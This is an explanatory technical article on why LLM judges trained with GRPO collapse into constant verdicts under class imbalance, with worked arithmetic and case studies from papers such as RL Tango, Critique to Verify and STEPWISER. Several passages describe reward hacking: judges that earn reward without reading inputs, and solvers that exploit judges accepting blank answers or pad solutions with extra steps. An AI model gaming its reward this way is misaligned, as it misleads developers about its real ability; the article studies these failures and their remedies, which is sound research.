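# How rewards for judging are won without reading the input: constant answers and memorised class frequencies

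## How an answer that ignores the input can earn a judging reward

In machine learning, a judge (sometimes called a verifier or critic) is a model that reads something and gives a verdict on it, such as that a solution is correct, that the second of two answers is better, or that an event has a 30% chance of happening. Many judges are now large language models, like the models that write the solutions and answers being judged, and developers train them much as they train a model to solve problems. They let the judge give verdicts, compare each verdict with a known label, and strengthen whatever led to the matches. A judge can earn much of this reward without reading its input, by giving the same verdict every time or by reporting how common each verdict is. Sometimes this earns more than a real attempt at judging would.

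Developers want judges because models often solve a task in only one try out of many. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pools all the attempts on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and finds at least one success on 98.9% of the tasks. A judge is needed to pick out the attempt that worked. Developers also use judges to train other models. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a language model checks each response against a set of criteria, and training uses its verdicts to update the model, so people don't have to mark every response. Practice at judging also seems to improve solving. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B only to criticise solutions, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.6% to 48.3%. Training it to solve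 problems raised the score to 56.7%.

### From a verdict to an update

The usual judging reward is 1 when the verdict matches the label and 0 when it does not. *RL Tango* (2025), a method that trains a solver and a judge in alternation, uses this reward and adds a smaller bonus for following the required format. Labels are easy to produce because a program can compare each solution's final answer with an answer key. The reward leaves out the judge's reasoning because that is much harder to check. Yang and colleagues note that, with only two possible verdicts, random guessing can be right half the time, and a critique full of mistakes can still earn the full reward.

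Reinforcement learning turns such rewards into changes in the model. A common method for language models is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of it into four steps. The model produces a group of outputs for the same prompt. Each output receives its reward. The rewards are then put on a common scale by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

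advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Finally, the update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage is relative and compares an output only with other outputs for the same prompt.

Suppose a judge in training gives eight verdicts on one wrong solution, six of them "incorrect" and two "correct". Each "incorrect" earns a reward of 1 and each "correct" earns 0, so the rewards have an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each "incorrect" then gets an advantage of +0.58 and each "correct" gets −1.73, so the update favours "incorrect". Developers hope this strengthens the reasoning that found the error. But because the model uses the same parameters for every input, the update can also make "incorrect" more likely whatever the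 input. Training on correct solutions has the opposite effect, but if the training data hold nine wrong solutions for every correct one, the two effects do not cancel.

When all eight verdicts agree, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, that such groups are common. This matters especially for a judge, because the group contributes nothing even when all eight verdicts are wrong.

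### Two directions of failure

A policy is the rule a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. In reinforcement learning, the word also refers to the model being trained. A null policy is one whose output does not depend on the input. Answering "incorrect" every time is a null policy, and so is choosing each answer by coin toss.

Either the judge or the model it grades can learn to ignore the input. A judge in training can earn its reward by always giving the same verdict. Verifiers have collapsed in this way, including one in *Critique to Verify* (2025) that drifted towards answering "False" to everything. When the graded model is the one in training, its reward comes from the judge. If the judge accepts an empty answer, the model can earn its reward by returning an empty answer to every question, and Gupta and Joshi list training runs that ended this way.

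These two failures need different remedies. A judge that always says "incorrect" is rewarded only when its verdict matches the label, as the rules specify, so the fault lies in the mix of labels or in a reward that treats every match alike. A judge that accepts a blank page has made a mistake, and changing the mix of questions does not correct it. A solver gets more reward from a blank page than from trying if the judge accepts the blank page more often than it accepts the solver's real attempts. For example, if the solver is right 30% of the time and the judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the judge accepts 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 28%, of the real attempts.

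### The null floor and the break-even condition

For the judge's own reward, the arithmetic needs three quantities. Let p be the share of correct items in the data. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct items that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect items that it rejects. Then

expected reward = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR.

Clinical psychologists call the same sum the hit rate of a test, as Vrieze (2016) does in the lecture slides *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*.

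A null policy accepts correct and incorrect items at the same rate, a. If a fraction p of the items is correct, its expected reward is p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a). This is linear in a, so "always accept" or "always reject" gives the highest expected reward, which is the larger of p and 1 − p. This maximum is the null floor. When 10% of items are correct, it is 0.9. A judge that has memorised the class frequencies and says "correct" at random one time in ten earns 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, which is less than it would earn by always rejecting. The floor is lowest, at 0.5, when both labels are equally common. For this reason, *SCI-Verifier* (2025), which trains a judge of scientific answers, equalises the two classes to address the stated concern that the model might otherwise rely on label frequencies instead of reasoning.

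When does reading the input pay? Take the case in which most items are wrong, so that "always reject" sets the floor at 1 − p. The judge beats it if

p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR > 1 − p.

Move the second term to the right-hand side and write FPR, the false positive rate, for 1 − TNR, the share of incorrect items that the judge accepts. What remains is p × TPR > (1 − p) × FPR, or

TPR / FPR > (1 − p) / p.

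The ratio on the left, called a likelihood ratio, measures how strongly an acceptance indicates that an item is correct. The right side is the odds against a randomly chosen item being correct. The condition means that the judge must accept more correct items than wrong ones. The ratio must exceed 1 at p = 0.5, 9 at p = 0.1, and 99 at p = 0.01. When most items are correct, the corresponding condition is that the judge must reject more wrong items than correct ones.

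This problem was already known outside machine learning. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, required a psychological test to lead to more correct decisions than using the base rates (the frequency of each diagnosis) alone. They complained that published studies almost never reported those rates, so nobody could tell whether a test met this requirement. Vrieze gives an example from a scale of the MMPI, a long-established personality questionnaire. At one cutting score and a base rate of 16%, the scale classified 74% of people correctly, while assigning everybody to the larger group would have classified 84% correctly. At a base rate of 45%, the same scale and cutting score classified 82% correctly, against 55% for the constant answer.

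### A thousand solutions

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 solutions, 100 of which are correct. It accepts 70 of the correct ones and rejects 810 of the 900 wrong ones. That makes 880 right verdicts, 20 fewer than it would get by rejecting every solution without reading any.

The judge is seven times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one (70% against 10%), but here it would need a ratio of 9 to match the constant answer. Of the 160 solutions it accepts, 70 are correct and 90 are wrong, so rejecting all 160 would have gained 20 points. The same judge would match the constant answer if 12.5% of the solutions were correct, and would beat it comfortably at 20%.

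Some real judges are less accurate than a constant answer. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which contain one. The judges reach accuracies of 0.85 and 0.90. A judge that answered "no violation" every time would have reached 0.917.

The remedy that Collot and colleagues recommend is to measure judges differently, and the thousand solutions can serve to compare the candidates:

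- Accuracy is the share of right verdicts, which is the judging reward averaged over the dataset.
- F1 concerns one class at a time. It is twice the number of items correctly assigned to that class, divided by the same number plus all the errors of either kind.
- Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of the two classes.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate.
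- The harmonic mean of the same two rates is twice their product divided by their sum, and it lies close to the lower of the two when they differ widely.
- Discrimination is TPR − FPR, also known as Youden's J. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

| Measure | The judge | Always reject | Always accept | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| F1 for "correct" | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
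| F1 for "incorrect" | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harmonic mean of class accuracies | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A null policy scores higher than the judge on accuracy, and also on F1 if F1 is computed for the more common class. The judge scores higher on the remaining measures in this example, but those measures do not all protect equally well against null policies.

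Macro-F1 never gives a null policy more than 0.5. It can still rank one above a judge of real ability when one class is rare enough. With 10 correct solutions in 1,000, a judge that accepts 9 of them and rejects 70% of the wrong ones has a discrimination of 0.6, as before, yet its macro-F1 is 0.44 and that of "always reject" is 0.50. The harmonic mean gives zero to any constant verdict, which makes it a good alarm for collapse. Against random answers it is weaker. One judge in the cases of Collot and colleagues catches 20% of the positive items and raises no false alarm at all. Its harmonic mean is 0.33, and a coin toss gets 0.5. (Papers sometimes print this harmonic mean under the name F1, as *RL Tango* does for a benchmark of errors in mathematical solutions, so a reader has to check which quantity a table holds.)

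Balanced accuracy and discrimination are the two measures on which a null policy cannot win. Every null policy, constant or random, scores exactly 0.5 on balanced accuracy and exactly zero on discrimination, whatever the class frequencies. Any judge that accepts correct items at a higher rate than wrong ones scores higher on both. This holds for the true rates, but on a small sample of the rare class a coin toss can still score higher by luck.

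Discrimination also determines whether a judge's grades can improve another model. Rad and colleagues show that the average gap in advantage between good and bad solutions under GRPO equals the grader's discrimination divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the value is positive, the graded model improves; if it is negative, the model gets worse; and at zero it drifts without direction. They tested this by deliberately corrupting the rewards while a small model learned to write Python programs, and the switch from improvement to decline came at zero, as predicted. In the example of the thousand solutions, the judge that scores 880 could teach another model something, but training on plain accuracy would favour the one that scores 900. That judge gives every solution the same mark, so every advantage is zero and the graded model learns nothing.

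The theory assumes that the judge's mistakes are random among good solutions and random among bad ones. Gupta and Joshi distinguish these errors from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer that a model can learn to produce. A judge that accepts every blank answer may still discriminate very well on an ordinary test set, because the test set contains none.

### Optimal, temporary or sensible

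A judge may output "incorrect" a thousand times in a row for different reasons, and the verdicts alone are not enough to identify which.

The constant verdict may be the best available policy under the reward. To maximise expected reward, a judge should accept an item only if, given everything it can extract from the input, the item is more likely correct than not. Vrieze states this rule in terms of odds, where the judge multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence and accepts if the result exceeds 1. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the evidence has to be more than nine times as likely to come from a correct item as from a wrong one. If no input ever gives the judge evidence that strong, "always reject" is optimal, and more training on the same reward will not change that. But a judge that loses to the null floor may still be able to beat it by accepting fewer items. If,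 say, 40 of the 160 acceptances in the example rested on strong evidence and 35 of those were correct, a judge that accepted only those 40 would score 930.

In other cases, the constant verdict is a stage that training passes through. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks first learn to give the average of the labels as their output for every input, and only later learn to tell inputs apart. They proved this for simple linear networks with bias terms (adjustable constants added to the signal), and observed it in image-recognition networks and in people who learned a classification task over three days. Their networks learned by supervised training, in which each example has its own error signal even while all outputs are identical, and that signal eventually moves the network past the constant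 answer. GRPO doesn't guarantee such a signal. Once a judge answers "incorrect" in all eight samples for nearly every input, including the correct ones, the rewards within each of those groups are identical and give the judge no signal to change. The constant verdict can therefore become permanent, even when a better policy exists.

The class imbalance pushes a judge towards rejecting everything. Yang and colleagues assume that over a short stretch of training a judge can gain accuracy on one class only by losing the same amount on the other. The expected reward then changes by 2p − 1 for each unit of true positive rate gained. At p = 0.1 this is −0.8, so each percentage point of correct solutions that the judge stops accepting raises its expected reward by 0.8 of a point. This argument gives the direction of the change but not where it stops. The judge in the example would first become one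 that accepts 60 correct solutions and no wrong ones, which would score 960 and be a better judge than before. Whether a real judge reaches that stage or goes on to reject everything depends on how well it can separate the two classes, and on whether its samples still vary enough for GRPO's comparisons to be useful.

Relying on a base rate can also be sensible. Vrieze imagines two clinics that use the same test, which detects 87.5% of cases and clears 90% of healthy people. In a clinic where a quarter of the patients have the disease, a positive result means a 74% chance of illness. In a clinic where 1% have it, the same result means an 8% chance, so a doctor who wants to be right as often as possible will tell every patient there that the disease is absent. This looks like a null policy, but the doctor has read the test and, if asked for a probability, would say 8% after a positive result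 and well under 1% after a negative one. Vrieze then adds a second, independent test that detects 70% of cases and clears 95% of healthy people. A patient in the low-risk clinic who is positive on both tests has about a 55% chance of being ill, so the doctor would now diagnose the disease, while a judge that has only memorised the class frequencies would still say it is absent.

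## Verifiers that learned to reject every solution

In 2025, two research groups training verifiers of mathematical solutions found that the verifiers were learning to reject every solution. In both cases, most of the training solutions were wrong, so "incorrect" was usually the right verdict. To correct this, *RL Tango* gives extra weight to the rare correct solutions, while *Critique to Verify* changes the mix of solutions the verifier sees.

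### A solver and a verifier trained in turn

The solver in *RL Tango* is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. The verifier is Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size that is weaker at mathematics. The researchers first fine-tuned the solver on a larger model's answers to 113,000 problems, to teach it to write its solutions in marked steps. The verifier got only 40 warm-up updates to learn the output format and reach a reasonable accuracy. The researchers then trained the two models alternately on 455,000 problems with known answers, updating the solver three times for each update of the verifier.

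The verifier comments on each step of a solution, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. Its reward depends only on that verdict and a format bonus of up to 0.8. The individual steps have no reference labels. The solver's reward uses the verifier's step marks along with the answer key. The hope is that a verifier trained to get the final verdict right will also learn where solutions go wrong.

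Early in training the solver is mostly wrong. After fine-tuning it averaged 25.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, with 66.6% on the easiest and 3.3% on the two hardest. Under the ordinary GRPO advantage, the verifier quickly collapsed to answering "incorrect" every time, which the paper calls "a trivial but locally stable solution". The paper plots training only for the repaired run, in which the verifier's F1 on the training data rises, so it doesn't show how many updates the collapse took.

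The group size helps to explain why rejecting every solution is locally stable. Each group holds five verdicts on one solution. If the verifier accepts 5% of the time whatever it reads, 77% of its groups consist of five rejections, and at 1% the figure is 95%. In those groups, all five verdicts receive the same reward for correctness. Differences in the format bonus may still change the model, but only in how it lays out its answer. When the verifier does accept a solution, that solution is usually wrong, because most solutions are, and the update then makes acceptance even rarer.

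### Critiques that mostly end in "False"

The verifier in *Critique to Verify* was better prepared. The researchers, who call their method Mirror-Critique, trained a solver with GRPO and kept the solutions it wrote during training. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared each solution with a reference solution and wrote a critique ending in "True" or "False". The researchers discarded every critique with a wrong verdict and fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on the rest. The fine-tuning was needed because the base models could hardly write a critique and tended to repeat the prompt or the solution.

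The researchers then trained the verifier with reinforcement learning, showing it the question and the solution but not the reference. It wrote 16 critiques of each solution, and each critique received the usual reward of 1 or 0 for its final verdict. The researchers subtracted the group's average from each reward but did not divide by the standard deviation.

Appendix D of the paper reports that when about 75% of the solutions were wrong, the verifier quickly shifted towards calling every solution "False", even though it had just learned from thousands of critiques how to find errors. The null floor on such data is 0.75. Sampling correct and wrong solutions in equal numbers lowered the floor to 0.5 and fixed the problem. On balanced data, the larger verifier's reward and F1 curves rise together. This is better evidence than *RL Tango* offers that the mix of labels caused the failure, because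 the paper plots the failing run and repairs it by changing the mix.

A collapsed verifier would be easy to overlook. At test time the system draws 16 solutions to a question and takes a weighted vote on the answer. Each solution's weight is the share of its critiques with the verdict "True", plus 0.15. If every verdict is "False", every solution has a weight of 0.15 and the result is the same as plain majority voting. With the smaller solver, majority voting reached 55.7% across the benchmarks, compared with 58.2% for the verifier trained on balanced data and 55.5% for the verifier that had only been fine-tuned. Total collapse would therefore have lowered the balanced verifier's score by 2.5 points, and the system would still have scored slightly higher than with the fine-tuned verifier, which does read the solutions.

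The paper's second measure, an "honesty score", can favour the collapsed verifier. It gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and the system abstains when the critiques' average support for the chosen answer falls below 0.20. A verifier that always says "False" would make the system abstain every time and score 0. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter verifier scores 32.7 overall, but −13.3 on the AIME 2024 contest problems and −5.2 on the Minerva benchmark, so always saying "False" would score higher on those two.

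### Why the slide goes towards rejection

Yang and colleagues derive the direction of the slide in an appendix. Their reward for a right verdict is 0.7, so with a share p of correct solutions the judge expects

0.7 × [p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR].

They treat the sum of the two rates, S, as fixed from one training step to the next. Putting S − TPR in place of TNR gives

expected reward = 0.7 × [(2p − 1) × TPR + (1 − p) × S].

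Only the first term changes with how lenient the judge is, which is where the factor 2p − 1 comes from.

In one of their runs, with Qwen2.5-7B, about 10% of the solutions were correct early in training and about 45% were correct late in training. The coefficient of TPR is 0.7 × (−0.8) = −0.56 at p = 0.1 and 0.7 × (−0.1) = −0.07 at p = 0.45. A judge that gives up ten points of true positive rate for ten points of true negative rate therefore gains 0.056 in expected reward early on and 0.007 later. The incentive to make this trade falls to an eighth of its earlier size but never reverses, because correct solutions never become the majority. For the unbalanced data of *Critique to Verify*, the factor 2p − 1 is −0.5.

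### How far the fixed sum holds

Discrimination equals TPR + TNR − 1, so if the two rates change while their sum stays fixed, the judge has become stricter or more lenient but no better or worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. This is exactly true of a null policy, whose discrimination is always zero.

There is some direct evidence that an early update acts this way on a real model. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models to say whether a program is correct or buggy, and whether a statement follows from a set of rules. Their reward differs from the usual judging reward because one of the verdicts earns a fixed amount without any check, but how an update spreads between items matters in both cases. On the logic task, they measured how strongly an update on one class moves verdicts on the other class, relative to verdicts within its own class.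 Before reinforcement learning the ratio was 1.03, so an update moved the verdict on every item almost equally, as if the model had a single bias towards one answer.

They also trained a code model on buggy programs only, the extreme case in which one class is missing. By step 30 it called none of the correct programs correct, down from 80% before training. This was a single run, but it suggests that a model's earlier ability to recognise correct programs does little to protect it when training includes none.

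However, a shared bias does not quite keep the sum fixed. The measurement concerns log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the model gives a verdict). When the log-odds shift by a small amount, a probability h changes in proportion to h × (1 − h), which is greatest at one half and vanishes near 0 and 1. If the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often, both acceptance rates change by the same amount and the sum stays fixed. But the judge in the example of the thousand solutions accepts 70% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If all solutions in a class are alike, the factors are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so each point of true negative rate that the judge gains by growing stricter lowers its true positive rate by about 2.3 points.

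For this judge, the pull on the bias is p × 0.21 − (1 − p) × 0.09. At p = 0.1 it is −0.06, still towards rejection. At p = 0.45 it is +0.045, towards acceptance, whereas the fixed-sum formula of Yang and colleagues gives a weak pull towards rejection. Their formula therefore suits a judge that can hardly tell the classes apart, as at the start of training, but becomes misleading as the judge improves.

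The same reasoning gives an estimate of where the slide ends. The odds that this judge accepts a correct solution are 21 times the odds that it accepts a wrong one, and a shared bias leaves that odds ratio unchanged. As the judge gets stricter, the factor for correct solutions rises from 2.3 times the factor for wrong ones towards a limit of 21 times. At p = 0.1, the pull disappears once the factor for correct solutions is 9 times as large. At that point the judge accepts 36% of correct solutions and 2.6% of wrong ones, and it earns 0.91, just above the null floor of 0.90. If the odds ratio is below 9 at this p, the judge slides until it rejects everything. When 25% of solutions are correct, the critical odds ratio is 3.

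In real training, a judge can overshoot the stopping point by chance and may then stay at total rejection, because it gets very little push back. Bottman and Oblomkov show that the expected push from a group is proportional to h × (1 − h), since a group must contain both verdicts before it can push the judge towards either one.

### Weighting the rare class

*RL Tango* addresses this by multiplying each advantage in the verifier's training by a weight that depends on whether the solution is actually correct. The weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions in that class. With 100 correct solutions and 900 wrong ones, the square roots are 10 and 30, so a verdict on a correct solution counts three times as much as a verdict on a wrong one. Because there are nine times as many wrong solutions, the correct ones still have only a third of the total weight of the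 wrong ones.

The table compares this with no weighting and with weights inversely proportional to the count itself. In the table, a wrong solution has a weight of 1, and a weighted solution counts as if the number of times it appeared in the data were equal to its weight.

| Weighting | Weight of a correct solution | Total weight, correct to wrong | Equivalent p | 2p − 1 | TPR/FPR needed to beat "always reject" |
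|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 to 900 | 0.10 | −0.8 | 9 |
| Inverse square root | 3 | 300 to 900 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Inverse count | 9 | 900 to 900 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

A judge with 70 correct acceptances and 810 correct rejections beats "always reject" only when the square-root weights are applied. Without them, the judge scores 880 and "always reject" scores 900. With them, the judge scores 3 × 70 + 810 = 1,020, and "always reject" still scores 900.

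However, an equivalent share of 25% correct solutions is the same mix on which the Mirror-Critique verifier collapsed. The models and settings differ, so the verifier in *RL Tango* need not collapse too, but the weighting alone leaves it a considerable incentive to reject solutions. The solver's improvement may have helped rescue the verifier. The solver's average on the five benchmarks rose from 25.8% to 46.1% over 200 updates, and this incentive weakens as more of its solutions are correct.

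The weights have to be applied after the division by the standard deviation, because all five verdicts in a group concern the same solution and so share a label. Tripling their rewards would also triple the standard deviation, and the division would cancel the change. The researchers also smooth the weights with a moving average, which makes sense because a batch holds 256 solutions, one per question. At 10% correct, about 26 of them are correct, and that number varies a good deal by chance.

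Weighting cannot fix a verifier that already rejects every solution, because when all the verdicts agree, the advantage is zero and multiplying it by a weight has no effect. The weighting has to be in place while the verifier still accepts some solutions.

*RL Tango* gives no measured comparison of otherwise identical runs with and without the weighting. The evidence for the weighting is the reported collapse under the ordinary advantage and the success of the full system. The finished verifier did not collapse. It averaged 43.9 on ProcessBench, a benchmark of errors in mathematical solutions on which rejecting everything would score zero.

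Yang and colleagues came closest to an ablation when they weighted rewards by the inverse of each class's share, which removed the 2p − 1 term from their formula. Critique accuracy on a balanced test rose from 74.9% to 77.4%, and training on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions gave 78.6%. Even their unweighted judge scored far above the 50% that a constant answer would get, so a large majority of wrong solutions does not always lead to collapse. Later systems also tend to balance the data. For example, *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives its verifier equal numbers of solutions labelled "correct" and "incorrect".

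Rewarding one verdict too heavily can cause the opposite bias. Bottman and Oblomkov varied the average reward for trying to demonstrate the bug in a buggy program, relative to the fixed reward for answering "correct". When the average reward was twice the fixed one, their two code models still recognised correct programs about as well as before. When it was three times the fixed one, the share of correct programs that they called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other after 100 steps.

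### What a constant judge does to the model it trains

A model learns nothing if its only reward comes from a judge that always gives the same verdict, whether it accepts or rejects everything. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a verifier that collapses into saying "Yes" to nearly everything, so the model it grades loses its training signal. In many systems, though, the judge supplies only part of the reward, and when its verdict is constant, the rest of the reward determines what the model learns.

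Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove this for a system of two models. A planner writes the reasoning, and a second model, the executor, which does not change during training, uses it to produce the final answer or program. Half of the planner's reward depends on whether the result passes a check. The other half is a judge's score for the reasoning, multiplied by the amount by which the reasoning raises the executor's success rate. Let q be the success rate with a given piece of reasoning and q₀ the rate with none. If the judge gives the same score c to all the reasoning in a group, the expected reward is

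0.5 × (1 + c) × q − 0.5 × c × q₀.

The second term is the same for the whole group, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the average. The factor multiplying q is also the same for the whole group and is positive, so it cannot change the order. The planner's attempts are therefore ranked by q alone, as they would be without a judge.

Han and colleagues also saw a nearly constant judge in practice when they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to score reasoning by a written rubric. It gave the top score to 573 of 600 samples. A planner trained with this judge solved 51.55% of the problems in four programming benchmarks. Training on the executor's success alone gave 52.28%, and training with a judge that had learned to tell good reasoning from subtly damaged reasoning gave 54.89%. The prompted judge therefore did not improve the planner, and its small deficit against using no judge may be due to chance or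 to noise from the few scores that did vary.

A constant verdict is harmless in this way only if it produces a constant score, and in *RL Tango* it need not. The solver there receives −1/K for each step marked incorrect, where K is the number of steps in the solution. Suppose the verifier marks every step incorrect as well as rejecting every solution. Each step then earns −0.2 in a five-step solution and −0.1 in a ten-step one, so only the longer solution's steps score above the average of −0.133 over all fifteen. *RL Tango* divides each step's difference from the average by the standard deviation, then adds up the results over the steps still to come. This gives the start of the long solution an advantage of +7.1 and the start of the short one −7.1. The solver would learn to write more steps regardless of their quality.

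The paper reports only that the collapse gave the solver poor feedback on its steps and harmed the joint training. Its design limits the damage, since the step marks start with a weight of 0.1, against 0.9 for the answer key, and their weight falls to 0.001. In a smaller experiment on the effect of bad step marks, the researchers froze an inaccurate verifier while a 1.5-billion-parameter solver learned to join the last letters of words. The solver made no progress for its first 20 updates, improved once the answer key dominated the reward, and still finished behind the baseline.

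A judge that gives every output the same reward can slow training without ruining it if the model sometimes has access to a reliable check. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) alternates a faulty verifier with one that is always right. When the faulty verifier came to reward every output, the model in effect learned only from the steps that used the accurate one, which delayed its progress but did not destroy it.

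## A judge of reasoning steps that learned to approve

The verifiers that drifted towards rejection graded whole solutions, most of which were wrong. A judge that grades single steps usually sees mostly correct ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) counts the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of mathematical solutions with steps marked by hand. Only 14.2% of the solutions are correct, but 73.1% of the steps are, because one mistake makes a solution wrong even if every step before it is sound. A judge could therefore be right about most steps by always answering "correct".

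Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *STEPWISER* when they trained a judge of reasoning steps with GRPO. They solved it by discarding some examples from the common class, and also measured how the judge performs when those examples are kept.

### Labels from sixteen attempts to finish

Marking steps by hand is expensive, so Xiong and colleagues used the solver itself to label them. They fine-tuned the solver, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, to divide its work into self-contained steps, six or seven per solution on average. They chose 40,000 problems that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and had it write 16 solutions to each. It then wrote 16 new completions from the end of each step. The share of these that reach the right answer estimates how likely the solver is to succeed from that point.

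The simplest way to turn this share into a label is to call a step correct if at least one of the 16 completions succeeds. This any-success rule is very lenient, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter solver it labels 70.2% of the steps correct. If the solver has only a 10% chance of success after a step, the chance of at least one success in 16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Even at a 5% chance of success, the step passes 56% of the time. A mistake that the solver sometimes recovers from will therefore often be labelled a correct step.

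*SCAN* (2025) traces the noise in these labels to their dependence on the model that writes the completions. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that "correct" labels are least reliable when they rest on few successes. Even so, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends the any-success rule for anyone who must rely on sampled completions. In its experiments, yes-or-no labels worked much better than graded ones after the noisiest data were removed.

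The ratio rule counts a step as correct if the share of successes after it is more than 0.8 times the share before it. If successes fall from 12 in 16 to 9 in 16, the ratio is 0.75 and the step counts as wrong, although it would pass the any-success rule. This stricter test lowers the share of steps labelled correct to 56.5%. Some of the extra "wrong" labels are due to chance in sampling. If the solver's chance of success is one half both before and after a step, two independent samples of 16 give a ratio of 0.8 or less about 28% of the time.

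### The judge with and without balancing

The judge starts from the same model as the solver. It reads the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, writes an analysis, and gives a verdict, which receives the usual judging reward. In early experiments, Xiong and colleagues saw that unequal label frequencies could lead the judge to answer "correct" in most cases. They therefore dropped steps labelled correct until both labels were equally frequent. Of 1,000 steps under the any-success rule, 702 are labelled correct and 298 wrong, so balancing removes 404 of the steps labelled correct and leaves 596 steps in total. This lowers the null floor from 0.702 to 0.5.

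They tested the judge on *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest error, if there was one. A judge must name that step or declare the whole solution sound. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, which Zheng and colleagues chose so that neither an overcritical judge nor one that misses errors would do well. A judge that approves every step gets all the sound solutions right and none of the flawed ones, so its score is 2 × 1 × 0 / (1 + 0) = 0. Its plain accuracy would be 35%, because 1,179 of the solutions are sound.

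With the ratio rule, the balanced 7-billion-parameter judge averages 60.5 over the benchmark's four subsets, compared with 47.9 without balancing. An appendix to *STEPWISER* gives the two accuracies behind these scores. Xiong and colleagues describe splitting the solutions by whether the final answer is right, which differs slightly from the original split. Some solutions reach the right answer through a faulty step, so even a judge that approves everything scores below 100% on the solutions with right answers. The last column of the table is calculated from the benchmark's own counts.

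| Subset | Wrong answers: balanced | Wrong answers: unbalanced | Right answers: balanced | Right answers: unbalanced | Right answers: approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.5 | 42.5 | 80.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 |
| MATH | 62.6 | 41.6 | 72.6 | 80.2 | 81.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.2 | 29.8 | 48.2 | 65.8 | 67.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 49.4 | 29.4 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 48.2 |

On solutions with right answers, the unbalanced judge always scores within two points of a judge that approves everything. It still locates the first error in 29% to 43% of solutions with wrong answers, where constant approval would locate none. Xiong and colleagues write that the bias grows during training and eventually leads to collapse, but the judge they scored had not collapsed.

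The average score alone would not have revealed the bias. When Xiong and colleagues kept the balancing but trained the judge to give its verdict without analysis, the average was also 47.9. That judge lost about as much accuracy on wrong answers, but its accuracy on right answers hardly changed.

Approving too many steps makes the judge less useful in practice. In one application, the solver writes a step, the judge accepts or rejects it, and the solver rewrites a rejected step up to five times. With the balanced judge, this raised the 7-billion-parameter solver's average accuracy on two sets of problems from 57.4% to 63.3%. A judge that approved everything would never trigger a rewrite, so accuracy would stay at 57.4%.

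Agrawal and colleagues prove a related limit for a system that draws many solutions and picks one that the judge approves. If a share p of the solutions is correct, and the judge approves all the correct ones and a share α of the wrong ones, the chosen solution is correct with probability p / (p + (1 − p) × α), however many solutions the system draws. At p = 0.3, this limit is 81% when α = 0.1 and 30% when the judge approves everything. Rejecting correct solutions does less damage here, because the system can make up for it by drawing more.

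### When all four verdicts agree

GRPO can correct a judge that approves too often only if its sampled verdicts on the same step sometimes differ. Xiong and colleagues sampled only four verdicts per step. When all four agree, their advantages are zero and the judge learns nothing from that step. A judge that approves with probability 0.95 will approve all four times with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The table gives the share of unanimous groups for other probabilities and group sizes.

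| Probability of approval | 4 verdicts | 8 verdicts | 16 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% |

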